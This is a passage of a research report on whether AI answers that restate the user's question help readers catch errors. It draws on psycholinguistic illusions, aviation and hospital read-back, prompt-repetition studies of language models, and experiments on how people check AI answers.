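An experiment by Hornby (1974), which Clark and Haviland describe, gave the opposite result. Each person heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second, and said whether the sentence was true of the picture. When the picture showed a girl petting a cat, one false sentence was "It is the boy who is petting the cat." The given part, that somebody is petting the cat, is correct, but the new part, the boy, is wrong. Another false sentence was "It is the girl who is petting the dog", where the given part, that somebody is petting the dog, is wrong. People missed 39% of the errors in the new part and 72% of those in the given part.

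The difference may come from where people had to look for the evidence. Glenberg and colleagues' students had both sentences in front of them and had to connect the second to the first to understand it. Hornby's participants had to check a sentence against something outside it. They had time to look at only a detail or two, and they spent it on the part the sentence presented as new information. The wordings Glenberg and colleagues compared also differed in more than one way, since the "new" endings were longer and contained a small argument of their own.

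A rater who reads a restated question is more like Hornby's participants. The evidence is in the prompt rather than in the answer, and De Langis and colleagues found that raters went back to the prompt in only about a quarter of trials. A rater in a hurry is likely to check the £66 and accept the description of the railcard without checking it.

The phrasing of a restatement may therefore matter. In Hornby's second experiment, every false sentence had an error of the "given" kind. People missed 26% of these errors in plain sentences such as "The girl is petting the cat", but 51% in sentences such as "It is the girl who is petting the cat." The plain sentence can present all its content as new, so people check more of it. By analogy, "Your railcard takes a third off one ticket" should make a misreading easier to notice than "With a railcard that takes a third off one ticket, you will pay £66",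 which puts the same mistake in an opening phrase before the price.

Ferreira and Lowder (2016), in *Prediction, Information Structure, and Good-Enough Language Processing*, argue that readers process given information only well enough to get by and save their effort for what is new. Part of their evidence comes from sentences such as "While Anna bathed the baby played in the crib." Readers first think Anna is bathing the baby, then discover that "the baby" is the subject of "played". They were almost always right when asked whether the baby played in the crib, but only about 50–60% of the time when asked whether Anna bathed the baby. The sentence actually means that Anna bathed herself.

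The mistake persists in the opening clause, where English often puts given information and a model often puts the user's conditions. Unlimited reading time reduced people's errors overall but didn't remove the extra difficulty. But unlike a sentence about a railcard, the test sentences were designed to mislead readers, and Ferreira and Lowder acknowledge that researchers had presented them without surrounding text.

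In Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), people read short paragraphs with contradictory statements and later tried to recall them. Those who hadn't noticed the contradiction often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither. Others explained the contradiction away. Otero and Kintsch attribute this to readers believing too strongly in their overall interpretation of a text, or in what they thought beforehand. An AI answer that opens by correctly describing the user's problem could likewise encourage the user to believe too strongly that the model has understood it.

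### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) described this error, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarizes their findings. Across four such questions, people who had the relevant knowledge gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time, despite a warning that some questions might be unanswerable. When the false name came first in a statement that people had to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the error.

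The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people compare the question with what they know and accept it if the overlap is good enough. Moses, like Noah, is a biblical leader, and everything else in the question is right. The illusion gets stronger as more of the other words match.

Restatement could create the same situation. If an answer repeats four of the user's conditions correctly and changes the fifth from "every ticket" to "each adult ticket", the four correct ones make the change easier to miss. A blatant change, such as turning the train into a ferry, would stand out. Subtle changes matter most for raters, who usually didn't write the prompt. A user who wrote it knows what she meant and may be harder to fool.

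Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four new experiments with 914 participants, using multiple-choice questions that always included an option for questions that can't be answered. In two of the experiments, some people could earn up to €12 for correct answers, and lost money for wrong ones. These are the combined results of those two experiments:

| | No payment for accuracy | Up to €12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the expected wrong answer to a distorted question | 45% | 39% |
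| Said that a distorted question couldn't be answered | 44% | 46% |
| Said that a sound question couldn't be answered | 11% | 11% |

The money reduced wrong answers a little, mainly because people chose "don't know" more often. It didn't significantly increase the number they got right. Paying raters for accuracy might similarly make them more cautious without helping them catch many more errors.

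Extra time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people to answer questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then to answer again with no time limit. On distorted questions, they were right 20.4% of the time at first and 35.9% after thinking it over. Their final score on normal questions was 92%, so the low scores weren't due to ignorance. More than half of the distorted questions that people eventually got right, they had also got right on their first try, so good checkers often seem to spot the error immediately rather than through reflection.

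The people who were fooled were less confident in those answers than in their answers to normal questions, even under time pressure. An interface that prompted readers to rate their confidence might bring out doubts they would otherwise ignore.

Cantor and Marsh (2017) found in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that expertise also reduces the illusion but doesn't eliminate it. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite evidence that the illusion weakens when the text is harder to read. Making an answer easier to read could therefore make it harder to check, because readers could more easily miss a wrong word.

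### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements, then judge the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. The largest recent analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combines 182 studies from 1977 to 2025 with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimates that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than an equally plausible new one about 60% of the time.

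If repetition had the same effect on someone checking AI answers, it would raise her acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 0.37 standard deviations each. The earlier hypothetical reader, who accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when they don't restate the question, would then accept 81% and 44%. These rates are close to the invented ones for answers that do restate the question, and her $d'$ would be unchanged.

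However, the effect applies to the statement that people see twice. An answer that restates the question repeats the fare and the railcard's terms, which the user already believes, but not the £66 total. An answer that says "The total is £66. So you will pay £66 in all" repeats the total, as does one with a closing summary. On this evidence, repeating the result is more likely than restating the question to make a wrong result seem true.

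The comparison is loose even for redundancy. Most of the experiments put other statements between the first showing and the second, so people may not know why a statement feels familiar, whereas someone who reads the same total in two consecutive sentences does. The meta-analysis also found that the effect varies a lot, partly with what people are told to do when they first see a statement, so a reader who is checking an answer may react differently from one who is skimming.

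The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily the mind takes something in. A repeated statement is easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that people were also more confident after judging repeated statements, whether or not the statements were true.

Psychologists disagree about how far knowledge protects people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can make statements seem truer even when they contradict what people know. They proposed that people rely on fluency first and turn to their knowledge only when fluency doesn't settle the matter. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) tested this against a model in which people consult their knowledge first. Existing data fitted both models about equally well, but two new experiments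 with 324 participants, designed to separate the models, favored knowledge first. If that is correct, repetition should matter most when readers have nothing to check an answer against, which is a common reason for asking a chatbot.

### What a comprehension score leaves out

Developers who want checkable answers might be tempted to measure readability, because a program can do it instantly. The best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, is

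$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means an easier text. The formula gives "you will pay £48" and "you will pay £66" the same score, since "forty-eight" and "sixty-six" have three syllables each. Redundancy can also raise the score. Adding "So you will pay £48 in all" to the stepwise answer raises it by about 1.2 points, because the average sentence shortens from 10.5 words to 9.3 while the syllables per word stay the same. Measures of cohesion that count overlapping words would also tend to give the longer version a higher score.

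Comprehension tests involve a reader, but they usually measure whether she knows what a text says. Someone who reads the wrong answer and reports that the tickets cost £66 has understood it. Asking how confident she is doesn't solve this. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) defines calibration as the match between people's confidence in their knowledge and what they can show they know. By that definition, a reader who feels sure she could pass a test on the £66 answer, and then passes it, is well calibrated even though she has the wrong fare.

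Comprehension matters for checking because a reader who can't follow the steps can't find the bad one. A low comprehension score is therefore a good reason to expect poor checking, but a high score shows only that the reader understands enough to start. Readers' own ratings of their understanding are an even weaker guide to how well they check. In Glenberg and colleagues' data, students who found the contradiction rated their understanding at 3 or 4 in 80% of cases, and so did 68% of those who missed it. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) explains that such ratings can mislead because a feeling of comprehension is often an inference people make about themselves rather than a direct reading of what they have understood.

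Glenberg and colleagues' method could test restatement directly with a small change. Researchers could keep the planted errors and the sound texts for comparison, but vary whether each text repeats its premises, repeats its conclusion or points back to a particular fact. They could then calculate $d'$, which measures how well readers tell flawed texts from sound ones, for each form.

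## Where saying the question back does real work

Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions over the radio so that the controllers can compare the repetition with what they meant. This practice is called read-back. Repeating a question can also help a language model answer it correctly. Researchers have measured both benefits, but a chatbot that restates a question may not provide either.

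### Read-back by radio and telephone

A controller tells a pilot to contact the next control center on 125.46. The pilot answers "twenty-five forty-six" and gives her call sign, and the controller listens for a wrong digit. If she had only said "roger", he couldn't have checked which frequency she heard.

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, reviewed ten hours of recordings from June 2016. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions, and pilots read back nine of them incorrectly (0.77%). Eight of the nine errors were wrong radio frequencies. The controllers corrected seven and missed two.

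Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 8,444 messages between airport tower controllers and pilots and found 19 wrong read-backs. The most common mistake was confusing the left and right runways of the same number. Controllers missed seven of the 19, a false acceptance rate of 37%, compared with 22% in the Kansas City recordings. With so few errors, the difference may be due to chance. Neither study counts how often controllers challenged a correct read-back, so we can't calculate $d'$.

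Even so, read-back clearly helped. In the towers, pilots got about one message in 440 wrong, but an error got past the controller in only about one in 1,200. Cardosi warns that controllers have difficulty catching these errors while handling other duties. Controllers corrected fewer than half of the 81 cases in which a pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used.

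The error rate depends on how strictly researchers score the read-backs. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, scored 51 hours of recordings in finer detail and found errors in about 71% of pilots' responses. Nearly all of these only left something out, but about 4% of responses contained wrong information, such as swapped digits. Wrong information was more common when a message covered two or more topics. A chatbot user whose question has several conditions might likewise have more reason to want them repeated.

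Hospitals borrowed the idea from aviation. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested it at three health care organizations in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*. Laboratory staff asked whoever took a critical result by telephone to repeat it, and in 822 calls the staff found and corrected 29 errors (3.5%). Read-back added 12.8 seconds to the average call, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which seems worthwhile for a critical test result. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many were missed. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014) also found a benefit in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*.

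*Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), requires the receiver to repeat the message and the sender to confirm that the receiver understood it correctly. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a similar rule for spoken orders in hospitals, in which the receiver writes the order down, reads it back and waits for confirmation.

The Advisory also describes a patient who received two doses of the drug Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it was a penicillin derivative, presumably because the patient was allergic to penicillin. If the staff had understood the order correctly, reading it back would only have confirmed it, because read-back catches errors in how a message is passed on but not errors in the message itself.

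### Grounding, in people and in machines

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe grounding, the more general process behind read-back. Two people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of understanding it, perhaps by nodding or making a relevant reply.

When the exact words matter, people often repeat them. British callers who asked an operator for a telephone number repeated it more than 70% of the time. In another exchange, one speaker gave his address as 49 Skipton Place, the other said "Forty-one", and the first corrected him with "Nine." The error came to light because the listener repeated what he thought he had heard.

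Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by them. Repeating the words shows only that the listener heard them. To show understanding, people often use a different description. When one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the listener asks whether that is Joe Wright. If the listener had the wrong man in mind, the speaker could tell from this question but not from a repetition of the original phrase.

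Spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines for travel bookings, often misrecognize speech, so they need to check that they have understood the user. *DialPort* (2016) describes two ways of doing this. Explicit confirmation asks directly, as in "You want to go to York. Is that right?" Implicit confirmation repeats the information while moving on to something else. The travel system in *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* confirmed the departure and arrival cities by asking when the user wanted to leave. A question such as "What time do you want to travel from Leeds to York?" saves a turn if both cities are right, but the user has to stop and correct the system if one is wrong. In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999) studied the cues people give after both kinds of question, in the hope that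 systems could learn to detect problems from them.

When a user notices an error, the system still has to act on the correction. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) gives one example in which questions about doubtful words cut a transcript's word error rate from 41.0% to 2.4%. In another, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe".

Confirming too much can also do harm. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system correctly transcribed "There something like that" but asked the speaker to repeat it. The speaker replied "There's something like that", and the system replaced the correct transcript with a wrong one. Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) found in *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* that asking the same type of question repeatedly also annoys people.

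### What a restated question can catch

Read-back works when the checker already knows the right message, the repetition reflects what the receiver understood, and the checker compares the repetition with the right message.

When a chatbot restates a question, a user who doesn't know the answer can still check the model's reading of the question, because she knows what she meant to ask. She may have no idea what four train tickets should cost, but she can tell at once that "a third off one ticket" isn't what she wrote. A rater who didn't write the prompt has less of this advantage.

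It's less clear that a restatement reflects what the model understood. A pilot repeats an instruction from memory, so a misheard digit is likely to show up in her read-back. A chatbot has the user's exact words and can copy them without error, however it then uses them. Typing also removes most of the mishearing that makes verbatim repetition useful on the telephone. A paraphrase reveals more, for the same reason that "Joe Wright" did.

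In *EchoPrompt*, Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023) had an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, rephrase questions before answering them. In one version, the rephrasing put the question first and the background after it. On a set of reading questions about census data, the model got 65.2% right when it had both the original and the rephrased question, but only 28.2% when it had the rephrased question alone. The researchers found that the rephrasings for some tasks had lost information.

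Model restatements can therefore be wrong, and read-back depends on that possibility. But on at least 37% of these questions, the model answered correctly with both versions and incorrectly with only the rephrasing, so it must have relied on the original as well. A model can therefore answer correctly after a faulty restatement or incorrectly after a faithful one. A pilot's read-back has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, in which a crew mistook their place in the departure order for permission to enter the runway. A crew could repeat such a message perfectly and still misunderstand it.

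Finally, a restatement helps only if somebody compares it with the question. Controllers do this as part of their job and still missed between a fifth and two fifths of the errors in these recordings. In De Langis and colleagues' study of how raters read, most raters never went back to the prompt. Users don't have to check, and it is easy to skip a restatement after twenty correct ones in a row.

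Software might do some of the comparing. Deng and colleagues built a system that compares pilots' read-backs with controllers' instructions, and it corrected 96.63% of the faulty read-backs in a partly artificial dataset. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a system that compares the meaning of key items rather than every word. The system accepted a read-back in which the pilot left out the airline's name but repeated the radio frequency correctly. A similar program could compare a chatbot's restatement with the user's prompt and flag any condition that changed.

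None of this would catch a wrong answer to a question that the model had read correctly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 wrong answers come from misreading the question, and that restating it reveals the misreading in 15 of them. A reader who catches these as often as the tower controllers caught wrong read-backs will find about nine. The other 80 wrong answers now come with an accurate restatement. If this reassures her enough to accept nine that she would otherwise have questioned, the benefit has gone. (These figures are invented, apart from the controllers' success rate.)

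Read-back also happens before anyone acts on the message. A chatbot usually gives its restatement and its answer together, which is fine for a question about train fares, since the user can correct the question and ask again. If the chatbot is going to buy the tickets, it should restate the request and wait for confirmation first.

The most useful restatement may be a short one covering only the doubtful part. Suppose the user had written "I have a railcard" without saying whose tickets it covers. "£48, if the railcard covers all four of you" shows her which reading the answer depends on. Repeating the number of tickets and the full fare as well would give her more to read without resolving the ambiguity. This fits what Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort, that people try to minimize the total work they do together to reach an understanding.

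The usefulness of a restatement also depends on the medium. Listeners may lose spoken words they don't repeat, but a chat user can scroll up to the question. Clark and Brennan point out that email is harder to follow because the reader has to remember what a message is replying to. By the same reasoning, a restated question should be more useful in an answer that somebody forwards to a colleague or rereads a month later.

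### Helping the model rather than the reader

Restating the question can also make the answer more accurate, even if nobody reads the restatement. In another example from Mekala and colleagues, Kelly has five quarters and two dimes and buys a can of pop for 55 cents. When they told the model to think step by step, it added up the coins and answered that she had 145 cents left, ignoring the purchase. When they told it to repeat the question first, it subtracted the 55 cents and correctly answered 90.

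One explanation is that these models process text from left to right. When a model processes "Kelly has 5 quarters", it has not yet reached the question of how much money she will have left. If the question appears twice, the model can process each word of the second copy in light of the whole first copy.

The second copy can come from the model itself, as in Kelly's case, or from whoever writes the prompt. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put each question into the prompt twice, with the words "Read the question again" in between. Both studies used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, without and then with the repetition:

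| Model | Who repeats the question | Answering directly | Thinking step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | The model | 16.4 → 20.7 | 49.3 → 44.6 |
| davinci-003 | The prompt | 19.5 → 24.8 | 59.0 → 61.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | The prompt | 77.8 → 79.5 | 78.8 → 80.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | The prompt | 11.6 → 13.5 | 49.7 → 56.7 |

Most of the gains are modest and vary with the wording of the instruction. When Mekala and colleagues told code-davinci-002 to "reiterate" the question instead of "repeat" it, the 4.7-point loss in the first row became a 1.8-point gain. The effect was larger on some other tests, such as MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, where repeating the question raised the same model's accuracy from 31.0% to 48.5% when it answered directly.

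Xu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when the question appeared two or three times. When Mekala and colleagues gave the model worked examples, its score on GSM8K fell from 63.5% with one repetition to 59.9% with five. They also saw no consistent improvement on multiple-choice tests, and GPT-3.5 got worse at reading questions when it had no examples to follow. Repetition helped ChatGPT in only 71% of Xu and colleagues' experiments.

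More recently, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested newer models in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sending the whole prompt twice to seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. At the significance threshold they used, chance alone would produce only three or four improvements and about as many reductions. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gains came from the repeated text, not just from the extra length.

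The largest gain came on a task designed to show the effect. The model received a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with the ordinary prompt and 97.33% right when the prompt was repeated. This would be expected if reading order is the problem, because the ordinary prompt makes the model process the whole list before it reaches the request. Gains on multiple-choice questions were also larger when the options came before the question.

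Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated the question but not the accompanying material in three question-answering datasets, and this neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the model still processed the text containing the answer only once.

### Does the benefit survive reasoning?

When Leviathan and colleagues also told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt lost most of its benefit, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They had expected this because a model's reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt. They also observe that reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, often learn to repeat the user's request.

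This evidence comes from ordinary models, current in early 2025, that were instructed to reason, so it may not hold exactly for models trained to reason. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so repeating the question in the prompt probably helps them little on problems of this kind.

The older results still matter for whether restatement can be a true sign of accuracy. Suppose a model repeats the question in a random half of its answers, and its MultiArith accuracy is 48.5% when it does and 31.0% when it doesn't. A reader would then be right to put more trust in the answers that repeat the question. Rewarding repetition would also raise the model's overall accuracy from about 40% to 48.5% once every answer repeated the question.

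The earlier calculations assumed that adding a restatement doesn't affect the answer, but it can when a model answers without reasoning. Even then, as in those calculations, a restatement that appears in every answer no longer helps the reader tell which answers are right.

Xu and colleagues found that when the prompt contained the question twice, ChatGPT's explanations reused more of the question's wording and its accuracy rose. Since the prompt caused both changes, this doesn't show that reusing the wording made the answers better.

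Reasoning models often do their working in text that the user never sees, or sees only in summary. If the model has already repeated the question there, repeating it in the final answer comes too late to affect the working. A visible restatement is then a weaker sign that repetition helped the model, and an answer without one may have had just as much help.

A developer can also put the second copy of the question in the prompt. Mekala and colleagues compared this with having the model write the copy and found almost identical scores on GSM8K, 63.4% and 63.5%. Leviathan and colleagues suggest training reasoning models on repeated prompts, partly because the models might then learn not to repeat the question themselves. Both approaches could give the model the benefit of repetition without adding anything to the answer the user reads.

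Hidden reasoning also makes a restatement less reliable as a check on how the model understood the question. The model may misread a condition in its reasoning but still copy it correctly from the prompt, which hides the mistake from the user. Or it may repeat the misreading in the restatement, where the user can see it. Researchers could find out which is more common by planting a misread condition in the hidden reasoning and checking how often the mistake appears in the restatement.

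## Experiments in which people check AI answers

Since 2023, researchers have measured how often people accept right and wrong AI answers ($H$ and $F$) in several experiments. None of those discussed here compares the same answer with and without a restated question. The closest ones test similar features, such as colored links between question and answer, or steps that each repeat the context they need.

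### Coloring the facts that an answer uses

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, proposed a highlighted version, which works like this:

1. The prompt gives the model eight worked examples and an instruction to follow their format.
2. The model writes the question out again and puts numbered tags around its key facts. A fact counts as key if the question would be unanswerable without it.
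3. The model writes its working and puts the matching tag around each phrase that uses one of those facts.
4. Software turns the tags into colors, so a fact in the question and its uses in the answer share a color.

In the ticket example, "£18", "a third off every ticket" and "four" might each get a color. The £18 in the working would then have the same color as the £18 in the question, while the £12 would stay uncolored because the model calculated it. The method both restates the question and uses color to show which facts in the answer come from it.

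It also makes models somewhat more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 22 sets of problems. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, the average gain was between 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points on arithmetic, question answering, logic and long texts. On puzzles that someone had altered so that the familiar solution no longer worked, the gain was about 9 points. (The paper gives 11.38, but that figure relies on an average of 40.50 for a model whose three scores average 50.04.)

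In one of the altered puzzles, the task is to find the largest value of $ab^2c^3d^4$ when the four numbers add up to 10, with the extra condition that $a$ is 10 and the others are 0. With an ordinary chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the extra condition and tried to solve the familiar problem. With a highlighted chain of thought, it used the condition and correctly answered 0.

Repeating the question accounts for part of the gain. Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on six datasets, with these average scores:

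| Model | Ordinary working | Question repeated | Question repeated, with tags in question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.7% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.1% | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1% | 85.4% | 87.8% |

Results varied widely around these averages. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, repeating the question raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 72.5% to 97.0% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 83.0% to 70.0%. Changes that large probably reflect the format of the answers more than the quality of the reasoning. In a broader comparison, with 17 datasets and five runs for each of two models, repeating the question raised scores by only half a point, less than the variation between runs. The full method raised them by 1.8 points. This fits the earlier evidence that repetition helps models that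 already reason step by step, but modestly and unevenly.

### Faster readers who miss more errors

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the colors help people check answers. They recruited 63 undergraduate and graduate students and assembled 120 answers, half of them wrong, to school mathematics problems and questions about a passage of text. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help. One group saw the highlighted answers, while the other saw the same answers without the tags.

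Both groups therefore read the same words. The experiment isolates the effect of highlighting, so it can't show whether restating the question helps or harms a reader.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
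| Acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.11 | −0.45 |

Nguyen and colleagues report the first three rows. The last two were calculated for this report from the group averages, with $H$ as the score on right answers and $F$ as 100% minus the score on wrong ones. Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% in the other group, and were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

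The harm is better established than the benefit. Students' scores on wrong answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the highlighted group and 22 in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, the drop on wrong answers is around 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The rise on right answers and the fall in $d'$ are each only about 0.9 standard errors. The safest reading is that highlighting made these students more likely to accept answers, with no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

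Part of the shift may come from the time limit, because Nguyen and colleagues recorded an answer as rejected when a student ran out of time. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout raised their score on wrong answers or lowered it on right ones.

### When more acceptance pays

Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, which is far more than a user of a good model would meet. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Let $p$ be the share of right answers. Highlights gain 5.66 points on right answers and lose 17.38 on wrong ones, so they raise overall accuracy when

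$$5.66\,p > 17.38\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 75%. In the pool itself, where $p$ was 50%, overall accuracy would fall from 75.5% to 69.7%.

But a person who accepts every answer without reading it has an accuracy of $p$, so she does better than the students with highlights once the model is right more than about 78% of the time. Reading highlighted answers beats both reading plain ones and accepting everything only when the model is right about 75% to 78% of the time, and then by at most 0.4 points.

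On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that readers would correctly judge 83.07% of GPT-4o's answers with highlights and 78.44% without. GPT-4o got 95.20% of those problems right with the highlighted method, so a reader who accepted every highlighted answer would score higher than either estimate. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models often got wrong, they estimate that highlights would lower readers' accuracy by an average of 2.17 points.

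As in the earlier hypothetical example, overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors get through. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. At the students' rates, readers would accept 28 of the 100 wrong answers without highlights and 45 with them, but the highlights would save about four hours. That trade might be good for trivia questions but terrible for prescriptions.

### What the colors didn't reveal

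Nguyen and colleagues print some of the wrong answers that students accepted. One responds to a question about fog that takes 241 minutes to cover every 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The answer correctly divides 85 by 5 to get 17, but then gives 17 times 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. A student who only checked 241, 5 and 85 against the question would find that all three matched and miss the mistake, which is in the multiplication.

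In another, Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. Every fact has the right highlight, and the answer works out that the club will pay ¥84. But it subtracts only Arash's own money from the cost, so it concludes that he is ¥330 short instead of ¥246.

Highlights have the same limitation as other pointers to the question, and they may also distract readers from facts that the model overlooked. In one passage, a football player kicks three field goals in the fourth quarter, from 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered that he had kicked two. A student who looked only at the highlighted text would also count two and accept the wrong answer.

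### Explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers too

In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with the material behind them. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and all of them had been written by other people to fool fact-checkers. The explanations came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which was given ten Wikipedia passages on each claim and reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

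Each of the five groups had 16 people. The table shows how often each group agreed with ChatGPT's verdict when it was right and when it was wrong. Some groups didn't see the verdict, so their figures show only how often they happened to reach the same one. The $d'$ values are calculated from the group averages.

| What people saw with the claim | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | $d'$ |
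|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |

People who read the explanations judged about 74% of claims correctly overall, and those who read the passages about 73%. Copying ChatGPT every time would have given 78%. The explanations took one minute per claim and the passages two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people judged only 35% of claims correctly, worse than the 49% scored by people who saw no evidence.

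Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to web pages, both, or neither. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

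| Theta's answer came with | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 5.99 | 5.44 |

The negative $d'$ values (again calculated from the averages) mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves.

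Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations didn't make these people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Si and colleagues compared explanations with passages of evidence, which is a much tougher comparison than a yes or no alone.

In the justification ratings, people gave explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to explain its answers, but would do almost nothing to favor explanations of right answers over explanations of wrong ones.

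### Length and repetition

The second experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* is the source of the earlier finding that longer explanations raise people's confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In it, 179 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was right after reading one of nine kinds of response. Each response expressed low, medium or high confidence, either alone, in about nine words, or with a short or long explanation. The long explanations had a median length of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model.

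The measure of discrimination was how often a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.57 with only the expression of confidence and 0.54 with a long explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the extra length was redundant. Three of the four full-length explanations printed as examples end by repeating the model's answer or how sure it is, as in "Thus, the correct answer is [A] velocity," while the short examples don't. A closing restatement may be partly why long explanations inspired confidence, but the experiment didn't vary it separately from the other added text.

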